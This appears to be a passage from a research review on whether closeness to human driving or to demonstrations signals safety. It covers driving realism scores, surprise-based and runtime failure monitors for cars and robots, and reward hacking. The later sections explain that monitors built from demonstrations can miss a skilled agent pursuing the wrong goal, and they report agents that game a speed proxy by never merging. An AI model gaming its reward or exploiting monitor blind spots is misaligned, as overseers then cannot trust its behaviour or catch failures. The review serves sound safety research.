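Cornelisse and colleagues compared a driver trained with a penalty for departing from human driving, a driver trained without it, and an imitation model called SMART. The first two learned by self-play, in which every vehicle in the simulation runs a copy of the same policy. SMART learned from 52 days of recorded driving. To measure collisions, they had each policy drive one car through 10,000 new scenes while the other road users followed their recorded paths.

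| Policy | Human data | Realism score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% |
| Self-play anchored to human data | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.6–0.7% |
| Self-play without human data | none | 0.680 | 2.1% |

Anchoring self-play to human driving clearly helped, especially with the worst collisions. The average change in speed at impact fell only from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second, but the largest fell from 14.80 to 7.36. The two policies looked similar in minor collisions.

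The reason seems to be speed. Without the anchor, the car was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver, but only 2.4 metres to the side. With the anchor, these distances fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The unanchored policy had mostly found the right path but drove it far too fast, because reaching the destination sooner earned more reward and there was no penalty for speed itself. This is close to the best case for comparing an agent with people, because the human data supplied something the designers had left out of the reward, without anyone having to identify it.

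But SMART, which scored highest on realism, was at fault in collisions more than twice as often as the anchored policy. In two of the three possible pairs of policies, the more realistic policy was also the safer one. The exception was SMART and the anchored policy, the two most realistic, which are the ones a developer would actually choose between.

A good imitator like SMART can crash more because its training rewarded it for matching people, not for avoiding collisions. A small error can take an imitator into a situation people rarely get into, where it has little data to imitate, and further errors follow. The anchored policy was penalized for collisions and had about 63 years of simulated driving to learn from them. Human data alone didn't make a safe driver. SMART was at fault in 12.5% of scenes when it had only 30 minutes of recordings, and the anchored policies drove substantially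 better than the cloned policies that served as their anchors. More human data didn't help them much beyond the first half hour. The realism score didn't change, and the at-fault rates were 0.7%, 0.6% and 0.8% with 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of data, which are within each other's margins of error.

The severity figures cover only the two self-play policies, so SMART's collisions might be more frequent but gentler. The policies also differ in many ways besides human-likeness, so the table can't isolate its effect. The absolute collision rates are also unrealistically high, since a rate of 0.6% per nine-second scene would mean more than two at-fault collisions per hour of driving. This is partly because replayed cars can't react, and some cut in so abruptly that no driver could avoid them. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies' rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

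The realism score tracked safety better when the policies differed more in quality. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took a policy trained on recordings from Boston and tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It scored 0.680 on realism and reached its destination in 42% of scenes. They then trained it by self-play on maps of Singapore, with a penalty for departing from the Boston policy. The best versions scored between 0.757 and 0.770 and reached the destination in 87% to 94% of scenes. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% of runs to 0.9%, and collision failures fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Realism and safety improved together here because a car that can't follow the local roads is both dangerous and unlike local drivers.

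Among the best versions, however, a gain of 7 percentage points in success came with a small drop in realism, of 0.012 points. Self-play without any human data reached its destination nearly every time but levelled off at a lower realism score. The recorded human drives, converted into the limited set of movements the simulator allows, had the highest realism score, 0.806, but succeeded in only 88% of scenes.

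These results suggest that a large drop in human-likeness is a reason to worry, but a small difference is weak evidence of which policy is safer. That is somewhat encouraging for an alarm, which only has to catch large departures, though the results don't show that it would go off in time.

The definition of "human-like" also matters. *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Alban, Ahmadi et al., 2025) calculates a "humanness" score from smooth acceleration and staying near the centre of the lane, without using any human data. In its intersection tests, the policy with the highest humanness (0.917) had the lowest compliance with traffic rules (0.669). In its car-following tests, the most compliant policy (0.917) had the lowest humanness (0.444). These are only nine results from two tasks, but the mismatch is not surprising, since a car can accelerate smoothly and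 stay centred in its lane while speeding.

### Do people prefer driving close to the recorded drive?

A simpler measure of likeness is the average distance between the path a policy plans and the path the recorded driver took. One can test it against human judgement by showing people two paths and asking which is better.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, did roughly this with 862 pairs of paths. They used the language model GPT-4 to label the preferred path in each pair, had people check the labels, and removed the unclear cases. The path closer to the recorded drive was the preferred one in 70.5% of pairs, where chance is 50%. A standard score based on written driving rules matched the preference in 56.5% of pairs, and their own system, DriveJudge, did so in 82.8%. DriveJudge uses a model to select the rules that apply to the scene, then a program to check them.

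So closeness to a human drive carries more information about quality than a fixed list of rules does. But it can't measure the quality of the human drive itself, because the distance from a recording to itself is always zero. Sun and colleagues asked annotators to judge 33,577 two-second clips of human driving in which the driver had scored badly on at least one written rule. The annotators called 15.3% of them failures. This is not the failure rate of ordinary driving, because the clips were selected for low rule scores, but a policy that copied those drivers perfectly would have a perfect distance score and the same failures. In one of the clips not judged a failure, the driver crosses into the opposite lane to get around a construction zone, which breaks a rule but is obviously the right thing to do.

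*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Waymo's own alternative, the rater feedback score, for rare and difficult situations such as animals on the road or a cyclist losing control. For each scene, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths and mark each out of 10. They take off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one path in each scene must be acceptable, meaning a mark of 6 or more.

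A policy's path gets the mark of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At normal speeds, "close enough" means within 1 metre to the side and 4 metres along the road after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five seconds. Outside these limits the mark falls quickly. If $s$ is the rater's mark and $r$ is the distance divided by the limit (whichever of the two directions is worse), the policy gets

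$$s\times 0.1^{\max(r-1,\,0)}$$

A path that is, after three seconds, 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 would score 6.3. The policy's score is its best result against the three rated paths, averaged over the two times, and is never below 4.

Xu, Lin and colleagues compared this rater score with the average distance to the recorded drive for 19 policies on the public leaderboard and found only a mild correlation. WayNet was among the closest to the recordings but had a much lower rater score than most policies. HMVLM had one of the best rater scores even though it was further from the recordings than many others. This is probably because difficult situations often have more than one good solution. If the recorded driver braked for an obstacle, a car that steers safely around it can be many metres from the recorded position after five seconds.

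This result for closeness is weaker than the 70.5% in *DriveJudge*, but the two don't conflict. The *DriveJudge* figure comes from comparing two paths in the same scene. This one comes from comparing whole policies, averaged over unusual scenes where the recorded choice is less likely to be the only reasonable one.

The rater score is also, in effect, a measure of distance from human choices rather than of safety, though it uses three reference paths instead of one, with a human rating for each. Under the marking rules, one safety violation loses as many points as unnecessary braking plus slow progress (raters can deduct more when several faults occur together). Because the minimum score is 4, a harmless path that nobody rated can get the same score as a path into a wall. The score improves on a single reference path by allowing for several good answers and recognising bad ones, but people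 must have looked at the scene beforehand, so a car on the road can't get a rating for a situation it has just met.

### Counting crashes on the road

Another way to measure safety is to count crashes. Waymo compares its driverless cars with an average human driver covering the same distance in the same cities. Over about 271 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off (357 fewer). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes across four cities overall. In one of them, Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

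A policy with perfect human-likeness would crash as often as human drivers do. Waymo's percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over those 271 million miles and that its own cars had about three.

Crash counts, however, take a long time to collect. Human drivers have a serious crash about once every 4.7 million miles, so it takes tens of millions of miles to show a difference with any confidence. By then the cars are on the road, and developers have usually changed the software several times. This is a large part of why developers use simulated collisions and likeness scores. None of the studies above checks likeness scores against crashes on real roads, so the evidence that these scores track safety comes from simulations and human ratings.

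Crash counts also mix different causes. Waymo's comparison includes every crash its cars were involved in, regardless of fault, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues tried to count only the collisions their policies caused. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and concluded that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably an accident in Austin in which a wheel came off and the passenger had a minor injury. The driving software wasn't to blame, and if the car was driving normally until then, comparing it with human driving would have given no warning.

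## Can unusual driving be flagged while the car is moving?

A moving car can't calculate the Waymo realism score, but it can forecast where each vehicle will go and check the forecast a second later. Waymo's researchers have built measures of surprise this way, but in their published examples they scored other drivers, not the automated car.

### Scoring a vehicle against a forecast

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) used a neural network trained on real traffic to predict vehicles' positions. The network forecasts several possible paths for each vehicle and gives each path a probability. It places a bell curve around each path for the vehicle's position at each moment, and the curves get wider further into the future. Adding up the curves for one moment gives a probability density over the road. When that moment arrives, the program looks up the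 density at the vehicle's actual position.

Plain surprise is awkward here. Even the most likely position has some surprise, and the amount depends on how finely the program divides up the road. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues instead compare the density at the actual position $x$ with the highest density anywhere:

$$\ln\frac{\max_{x'}p(x')}{p(x)}$$

This score is zero when the vehicle is exactly where the forecast put it. If the forecast is a single bell curve, a car 1.5 metres to the side of its forecast position scores 4.5 nats when the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, but only 0.5 nats when it is 1.5 metres. The same deviation therefore scores much lower when the forecast is less certain.

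They also compare an old forecast with a new one for the same moment. When a car brakes hard, its forecast position changes before its actual position does, so this comparison can detect the braking earlier. However, the KL divergence between the two forecasts also rises when nothing odd has happened. If a car has its indicator on, the driver might be about to change lanes or might have forgotten to turn it off. Evidence for either raises the divergence, though neither is surprising. Their own measure, Antithesis, counts only outcomes that the old forecast made unlikely and the new one makes more likely.

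They demonstrated the measures on two events that Waymo cars had recorded: one car suddenly cutting in front of another, and a car stopping abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis was zero more often than the KL divergence, as they intended. But they chose both events for their surprising manoeuvres, so the demonstration does not establish a false positive rate.

When another driver behaves surprisingly, the automated car has a reason to be careful, but the surprise isn't evidence that the automated car is doing anything wrong. The surprising behaviour may also be irrelevant. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give the example of an unexpected stop on a parallel road, which a driver can ignore. They suggest counting an event as a traffic conflict only if the vehicles are close together and the behaviour is surprising, because people often pass close to each other on purpose.

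The same forecast could score the automated car just as it scores other vehicles. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues propose using their measures to check how predictable an automated car is, both during development and on board. Predictability seems a better reason than most to care about human-likeness, because other drivers can misjudge a car that behaves unexpectedly, even if the manoeuvre is otherwise sound.

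### Abnormal driving and dangerous driving

Two studies from Mercedes-Benz and Ulm University report error rates for detecting abnormal driving. In *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (2021), Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues had people drive two cars on a simulated highway, sometimes normally and sometimes badly. In *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (2022), Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues replayed real city traffic while a person controlled one car with a keyboard. Both studies trained their detectors only on normal driving.

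| | Simulated highway | City streets |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80 simulated scenes | 205,942 real recordings |
| Types of abnormal driving | 11 | 13 |
| Best AUROC | 86.3% | 76.8% |
| AUROC when assuming constant velocity | 83.1% | 72.3% |
| False positive rate when catching 95% of abnormal moments | 50% | 76% |

These rates are for single moments, of which there are ten per second. On the city streets, a detector set to catch 95% of abnormal moments would flag normal driving seven or eight times a second. Some of these false alarms may be due to the keyboard, since a person also used it to drive the normal test scenes. A usable alarm would have to combine many moments or miss many more of the abnormal ones.

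The constant-velocity method predicts that a car will keep its initial speed and direction, then measures the error. It did nearly as well as the neural networks, which suggests that much of what they detect is sudden movement. In the highway test, the best detector had an AUROC of 99.7% for skidding but only 73.2% for driving the wrong way, its lowest score for any type of unusual driving. A wrong-way driver can hold a steady speed in a straight line, and this detector used changes in position, not the position itself. In the city test, adding the map and the other vehicles to the detector's inputs made almost no difference.

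The city benchmark defines abnormal driving as "all uncommon and rare scenarios", whether or not they are dangerous. Driving against traffic, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane account for 35% of the abnormal moments, and most people would call those dangerous. Another 19% are cancelled or last-minute turns, which might cause a crash on a busy road but would often be harmless. A detector that flagged only the dangerous moments would therefore score worse on this benchmark than one that flagged all the unusual ones.

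Researchers have since tried large pretrained models on driving scenes. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and treats anomaly detection, risk assessment and accident prediction as separate tasks. That separation makes sense because the labels above are only loosely related to risk.

### Handing over control

Zhang and Cho's *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) introduced SafeDAgger, an early monitor of the automated driver itself. They trained a neural network in a racing simulator to drive from camera images by imitating a reference driver, a rule-based program that knew the exact positions of the road and the other cars.

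A second network then used the imitator's internal features to predict whether its steering would differ from the reference driver's by more than 2.5% of the full steering range. If the network predicted that it would, the reference driver took over. The network made this prediction without consulting the reference driver, which matters when that driver is a person, because developers can't consult a person thirty times a second.

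Zhang and Cho tested the system on three new tracks. After ordinary imitation learning, the imitator drove poorly alone but perfectly with the monitor, which gave the reference driver control 7.1% of the time on empty tracks and 10.8% in traffic. They then retrained the imitator on the situations the monitor had flagged. After three rounds, it drove perfectly without help, and the monitor handed over control less often. The monitor mostly seemed to flag images with other cars or the start of a sharp bend, so predicted disagreement coincided with harder driving.

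But "unsafe" here meant only that the steering would differ. The comparison ignored braking, and Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that about a fifth of the initial training images would count as unsafe. They also don't report how many handovers prevented a crash.

The rule-based driver could take over instantly because it already had complete information about the scene. If a person took over at the same rates, they would drive for four to six and a half minutes per hour, in many short, unpredictable stretches. Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicted disagreement one second ahead, with similar results, but a second is very little time for someone who hasn't been watching the road. A driverless taxi has no one to take over, so its monitor would need to trigger some other safe response, such as slowing down or pulling over.

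Cohen and colleagues later gave the same basic idea a firmer mathematical basis with an imitator that asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) instead trained a monitor to predict safety violations from an agent's estimates of its future reward, using the agent's own test runs labelled as safe or unsafe. On three standard test problems, it predicted violations about halfway through a run, with few false alarms. Because the monitor predicts danger directly, it can learn to ignore harmless departures, but it needs examples of violations to train on.

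### The freeway closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into work zones. Potter also reports that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo then paused freeway rides throughout the US.

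The reports include no test of whether a comparison with human driving would have caught this, so what follows is reasoning from how the methods work.

There would be almost no human data from inside the closure, because ordinary drivers aren't supposed to be there and the few vehicles that belong there are doing roadworks. Gao and colleagues note that real-world datasets often lack rare cases even where people do drive. A reference policy would have to extrapolate from ordinary freeway driving, where the most normal behavior is to stay in lane at a steady speed. A car driving calmly through a work zone could therefore get a very low surprise score. A score for unfamiliar situations might rise in the presence of cones and machinery, but it might rise just as much for a car correctly following a diversion past them.

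Flagging the car at the entrance to the closure is more promising, because many people drive up to closures and move over, and a company could record them. If the monitor relies on vehicle paths and a stored map, like the most informed of the city detectors, the closed lane still looks open and the car appears to be driving straight on normally. If it can recognise cones, surprise should rise before the car passes them. But the driving program presumably has the same cameras, so the monitor helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

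The police traffic break looks like a better case for comparison with people. Even without any recordings of traffic breaks, the surrounding drivers demonstrate what to do by slowing down and staying behind the patrol cars. To flag a car that tries to get past, a monitor would need to compare it with those drivers as well as with a policy trained in advance.

### Judging a car against a careful driver

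Human data can also set a minimum standard without requiring the automated car to drive like a person. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a model of how quickly an attentive, unimpaired driver responds when a crash is imminent. They cite a UN regulation on automated lane keeping as an existing benchmark based on human performance. A Waymo researcher told the magazine Autonomous Vehicle International that the company uses the response-time framework.

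The data came from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 people on their everyday drives. Engström and colleagues reviewed 60 crashes and near-crashes in which the recorded driver was closing in on the vehicle ahead. They excluded 14 because the driver had looked away and one because the driver was drowsy. After a few other exclusions, 36 remained.

For each event, two people marked the first surprising sign of trouble on the video, such as brake lights with no visible traffic ahead. They also marked when it became clear that the gap was closing, which they defined by how fast the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view. The time between these two points is the ramp-up time. The best-fitting line, in seconds, was

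$$\text{response time}=0.63+0.47\times\text{ramp-up time}$$

The model driver responds after 0.63 seconds when the danger is obvious at once, and after about 1.6 seconds when the danger takes two seconds to become clear. A fixed allowance of 1.25 seconds, which an earlier researcher proposed for brake lights, would be too lenient in the first case and too strict in the second.

The fit is fairly loose, with a correlation of 0.55. Engström and colleagues also checked the formula against four driving-simulator experiments, where it explained 62% of the variation in average response times. The largest error was in an experiment where drivers took 3.16 seconds on average to respond and the formula predicted 2.36. Three of the four experiments had longer ramp-up times than any of the 36 events, so its predictions for those three were extrapolations.

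An evaluator can judge an automated car by putting the model driver in the same conflict and comparing when each responds. If the ramp-up time is one second, the model driver responds after 1.1 seconds. An automated car that brakes after 0.3 seconds meets the standard, though it may be very unlike a human driver. A car that takes two seconds fails, even if many distracted people are that slow. The test covers only timing, so a car could pass by responding quickly and still steer into something.

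The hand-marked version works only after the event. For an automatic version, Engström and colleagues replaced the annotators with a forecast of the other vehicle's path. Surprise $s(t)$ about that vehicle builds up a quantity $A(t)$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=k\,s(t)+\lambda A(t)+v(t)$$

Here $k$ sets how strongly surprise counts, $\lambda$ makes old evidence fade, and $v(t)$ is random noise. The model driver responds when $A$ reaches 1. The demonstration used a single simulated cut-in. In principle, a car could run such a model alongside its own driving program and raise an alarm if the model driver has reacted but the car hasn't.

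*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the manoeuvre itself. Its simulated driver predicts several paths for the other vehicle and accumulates surprise when its current plan no longer looks likely to achieve its goals, which include avoiding a collision and staying on the road. When enough surprise builds up, the simulated driver searches for a new plan, which can involve braking, swerving or both. This surprise measures how badly the plan is working, not how unusual the plan is compared with what human drivers do.

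Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to match how people behave when a vehicle ahead brakes and when an oncoming vehicle crosses into their lane. With the same settings, it also closely reproduced how people responded when a vehicle failed to yield at an intersection. They chose this approach partly because driving datasets contain too few examples of collision avoidance for a model to learn it reliably from data alone.

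These reference drivers need a conflict to respond to, so on an empty stretch of closed freeway there is no response time to compare until a worker or a truck gets in the way. The error there is entering the closure at all. A rule against driving past the cones would identify it without any human data, provided the car recognises the cones. The rule would need exceptions, such as when a police officer waves traffic through.

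## Do monitors built from demonstrations catch robot failures?

Engineers can test monitors more directly on robots that learn from demonstrations than in driving. They build a monitor from successful runs only, let the robot attempt the task many times and count how many of the failed runs the monitor flags. The best monitors have caught more than 90% of failures with few false alarms. But a monitor that works well on one task can be nearly useless on another, or on the same task with a different robot policy. Many monitors also raise false alarms in unfamiliar scenes that the robot can handle.

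### Checking the plan or checking the scene

Most policies in these tests plan several steps ahead, carry out the first part of the plan and then plan again. If a plan covers 16 steps and the robot re-plans after eight, the last eight steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced statistical temporal action consistency (STAC), which measures how much the two plans differ over those moments. A robot can reasonably pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but if its plans keep switching between the two, it may well hit the obstacle.

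Because the policy is probabilistic, two plans can also differ by chance. STAC therefore samples many plans each time and calculates a distance $D$ between the old and new distributions, such as the KL divergence. It adds up these distances over the run:

$$\eta_t=\sum_{i\le t} D(\text{old plan}_i,\ \text{new plan}_i)$$

STAC raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level that about 95% of successful runs never reach. It compares the policy with itself a moment earlier, not with human behaviour. The link to demonstrations is indirect, because a policy trained on them should plan steadily in situations they cover and may plan erratically elsewhere.

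logpZO is the squared-length score, described earlier, that Xu and colleagues based on a normalizing flow. Its input combines image features with the state of the robot's arms. logpZO ignores the robot's plans and measures only how far the scene lies from the demonstrations.

### How many failures the monitors caught

Xu and colleagues tested both scores, along with seven others, in a system called FAIL-Detect. Their four simulated tasks were putting a square nut on a rod, dropping a can into a bin, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame. With their main type of policy, they ran each task 1,000 times in normal conditions and 2,000 times with a camera that shifted up 10 cm partway through the run, as if someone had bumped it. On real robots, they tested folding a towel and wiping up a spill, with at most 50 runs per setting.

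The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. These averages somewhat overstate the performance an engineer could expect, because the engineer would have to choose a score before knowing which works best. logpZO was the most consistent score, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons.

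The results on real robots are also less certain. In normal conditions, one towel-folding policy failed in 2 of 50 runs, so a monitor could catch only 0%, 50% or 100% of its failures.

When logpZO did raise an alarm, the timing often matched a mistake by the robot. Its score jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper, both arms dropped the hammer, and the second fold of the towel went wrong. It was also among the three fastest scores in seven of the eight simulated settings.

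STAC was much slower. Successful runs of the nut task took 151 steps on average, but STAC's average alarm came at step 352, by which time a timer would have revealed the problem. The delay comes largely from how STAC sets its threshold. It raises an alarm only after a run has built up more disagreement than almost any successful run does from start to finish, so an early alarm requires plans that disagree far more than usual. Xu and colleagues tried a threshold that changes during the run, which brought the average alarm forward to step 119. By their measure, accuracy improved in five of the eight simulated settings and fell in the other three.

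### Unfamiliar scenes the robot can handle

Some of the monitors flagged nearly every run on the real robots when conditions changed. The towel-folding policy still succeeded in 58% of its runs with a crumpled towel, so a monitor that flagged every run would have stopped those successful runs too.

Successful runs in the new conditions were often slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues partly defend the alarms by suggesting that some of these runs should perhaps count as failures. That is reasonable for a robot that has to move smoothly, but it means the false positive rate depends on how strictly someone defines success.

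Agia and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated task in which two robots close a box. The policy succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three monitors that measured how much the images differed from those in earlier successful runs caught every failure but also flagged every success. STAC caught 99% of the failures and flagged only 7% of the successes. It raised fewer false alarms because unfamiliar boxes don't trigger it as long as the robot's plans remain consistent.

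But on another of their tasks, pushing a T-shaped block, distance from earlier successful runs predicted failure fairly well. How well this kind of monitor works depends on whether the policy fails in situations that look unusual, which an engineer can't know from the demonstrations alone.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's sampled plans are widely scattered. The monitor measures scatter by entropy instead of variance. If half the plans have the robot grasp a cup from the side and half from above, the variance is large even though the robot has two clear options. Entropy stays low as long as the plans form tight clusters.

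Requiring both warnings should prevent false alarms when the robot handles a new scene confidently, but the monitor also raises no alarm when the robot is confident and wrong.

### Telling anomalies from failures

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) separates deciding whether something is unusual from deciding whether it matters. Its dataset, BotFails, contains recordings of a person remotely controlling a robot arm to do ten household and industrial tasks, such as making coffee and sorting screws. Some recordings include harmless oddities, such as someone walking past in the background, and others include real failures, such as a spilled cup.

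The monitor, FIDeL, divides each camera image into patches. For each patch and each moment of the task, it stores the average appearance in the demonstrations and how much that appearance varied. It then finds the moment in the demonstrations that best matches the current image, allowing for things that have moved, so it doesn't penalise a robot for working more slowly than a person. It uses the remaining mismatch as its anomaly score.

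Rolland and colleagues first tested how well different scores pick out unusual images, whether harmless or not. They used BotFails and recordings of a robot soldering on its own:

| Score | AUROC on BotFails | AUROC on soldering |
|---|---|---|
| FIDeL's mismatch score | 70.5% | 86.7% |
| logpZO | 65.2% | 82.6% |
| Plain likelihood under a flow | 58.3% | 76.2% |
| Reconstruction error | 49.9% | 81.1% |
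| STAC | not applicable | 53.6% |

Reconstruction error measures how badly a network restores an image after compressing it. On BotFails it did no better than chance, perhaps because such networks can often restore unfamiliar images too. STAC needs a policy's planned actions, which BotFails doesn't include because a person controlled the arm.

Even the monitor with the best score on BotFails would rank an unusual image below a normal one about 30% of the time. Detecting real failures is harder than detecting anomalies. When Rolland and colleagues counted only real failures as correct alarms, the share of harmless soldering images that their monitor did not flag fell by 23%.

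To reduce these false alarms, FIDeL passes each flagged image to Qwen 2.5, a model that can interpret both images and text. The model also receives a description of the task, the matching image from the demonstrations and a map of the most unusual areas, and it classifies the anomaly as a failure or harmless. With this filter, the system flagged 85.8% of failure images and wrongly flagged 25.2% of the others. The filter also dismissed a few real failures.

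Distance from the demonstrations determines what the system checks, but the judgement about harm comes from a model with general knowledge and a written description of the task. This weakens the argument that a monitor of normal behaviour doesn't need anyone to define failure. Someone still has to describe the task, although they don't have to list every possible failure.

### The surgical robot

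Huang and colleagues got the best results of these studies with the wrist-camera monitor described earlier. The tasks were picking up a needle, placing a ring over a post, pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube. They also tested other monitors on the same runs, and tested each camera separately:

| Monitor | Wrist camera: failures caught | Wrist camera: false alarms | Fixed camera: failures caught | Fixed camera: false alarms |
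|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from past images and commands | 95.6% | 2.5% | 46.2% | 0.0% |
| The same without commands | 83.4% | 3.8% | 46.9% | 2.5% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% | 47.2% | 2.5% |
| Random network distillation | 42.2% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 1.2% |
| Vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% | 20.3% | 12.5% |

Huang and colleagues' monitor has an advantage over logpZO when each image looks normal but the sequence doesn't. When they altered the robot's controls so that it no longer moved exactly as commanded, their monitor caught all 20 failures with the wrist camera, and logpZO caught 6. A frozen picture of a normal scene still looks normal, so when a camera froze, logpZO caught only 1 of 10 failures, while their monitor caught 9.

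Using recent images as context can also make a monitor miss failures when the scene is unfamiliar from the start, because what follows can look like a normal continuation. When the needle task began from an unfamiliar position, the fixed-camera version of the monitor caught 3 of 20 failures, while logpZO caught 19.

The difference between the wrist camera and the fixed camera is as large as the difference between good and mediocre methods. Most failures happen at the tip of the instrument, which the wrist camera shows up close. Combining the cameras barely helped, because the wrist camera already caught nearly every failure that the fixed one did.

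The 95.6% detection rate may also slightly overstate how well the monitor catches failures that arise on their own. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the 320 failures deliberately, for example by forcing the gripper open or moving the tissue. The monitor caught 98.7% of these, but 87.8% of the 90 failures that the robot's own policy produced. The gap was much wider with the fixed camera, where the monitor caught 56.5% of the deliberate failures and 20.0% of the policy's own. All the tests used simulated organs or synthetic tissue, so they don't show how well the monitor would work across the variety of real patients.

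One of their checks compared the robot's successful runs with human demonstrations kept out of training. The robot's typical peak anomaly score was 2% to 8% lower than the human operator's, and its scores also varied less. A successful imitator can score as slightly more normal than the person it learned from, presumably because it reproduces the operator's usual movements and leaves out some of the variation.

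### Robots that follow written instructions

Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for two of these models, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real tasks with about 80 runs each.

Their system raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high. One measures how far the policy's internal features are from its features on the training data. The other is a simpler version of STAC that compares consecutive plans without sampling many alternatives. Together they add no more than 3 milliseconds to each planning step, which is fast enough for a working robot.

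The combined monitor caught between 33% and 100% of failures, depending on the task and the model, and flagged between none and a third of successful runs. Its two parts, which measure distance from the training data and consistency between plans, often disagreed. On a kitchen task, the distance measure caught every X-VLA failure but only 1% of π0.5 failures, while the consistency measure caught 89% of the π0.5 failures. Good results on one policy are therefore weak evidence that a monitor will work on another, even for the same task.

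The original STAC was even less predictable. With X-VLA, it caught every failure on a task with cups and none on the other five tasks. Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold from only 20 successful runs, so one unusual run could push it too high. They also sampled only 32 plans at a time, compared with 256 in Xu and colleagues' tests. STAC may also have missed failures because it reacts when a policy chooses between two equally good options. If this happens often in successful runs, it raises the threshold, and STAC misses real failures.

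In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu (2026) train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, using labelled failures as well as successes and focusing on the period just before a failure. At the same false positive rate, the classifier improved early detection by up to 30% over the best earlier learned method.

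They also set limits on the rates of missed failures and false alarms. On tasks outside the training data, these limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods. This large improvement required examples of failure (their dataset has 3,180 labelled episodes), so a monitor trained this way loses the main advantage of using demonstrations alone, which is not needing such examples.

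### Clumsy robots and robots with the wrong goal

Nearly all the failures in these studies come from a lack of skill or from faulty equipment. The robot drops the nut, misses the post or gets stuck because the towel looks different. Its policy was trained to imitate people doing the task, and the robot fails because the policy can't imitate them in that situation.

A robot that skilfully pursued the wrong goal would give these monitors much less to detect, because it could plan consistently, grip firmly and move smoothly through a familiar scene. None of the studies tests such a robot, but a few of their harder cases come close. Agia and colleagues separately tested failures in which the robot mostly acted consistently but made no progress, such as confidently putting an object in the wrong place. STAC caught only 44% of these. Seligmann and colleagues say that their monitor can miss a robot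 that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its features and movements both look normal. Rolland and colleagues note a similar problem with pressing buttons in the wrong order, where each image can match some moment in the demonstrations.

Agia and colleagues raised detection of the consistent failures to 93% by adding a vision-language model that uses video of the run to assess whether the robot is making progress. The false positive rate rose by 7 percentage points. Their results depended heavily on the video, since GPT-4o flagged every run of the box task when given only a single image. Huang and colleagues' vision-language monitor also received a history of images, yet with the wrist camera it flagged failed and successful runs at almost the same rate. In principle, this kind of check can recognise a wrong goal because it compares what the robot is doing with a description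 of what it should be doing, regardless of how closely the robot's movements resemble a person's.

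## Does distance from a trusted policy reveal reward hacking?

Designers can rarely put everything they want into a reward, so they usually train an agent on a proxy that is easier to measure. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward, which represents what the designers wanted. A reward hacker can be highly skilled, unlike the clumsy robots in the last section. In simulators, distance from a trusted policy has revealed reward hacking fairly reliably when researchers compared the situations the agent got into, but less reliably when they compared only its actions. For language models, distance roughly measures how far training has gone, and it can miss specific exploits.

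### Cars that never merge

Pan and colleagues trained agents to control cars joining a highway from an on-ramp. The other cars followed a standard model of human driving. The researchers wanted short commutes, but used the average speed of all the cars as a proxy reward. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there. The many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose, but the cars on the ramp never arrived. This change in behavior was abrupt as the networks grew, so the behavior of the smaller agents did little to predict it.

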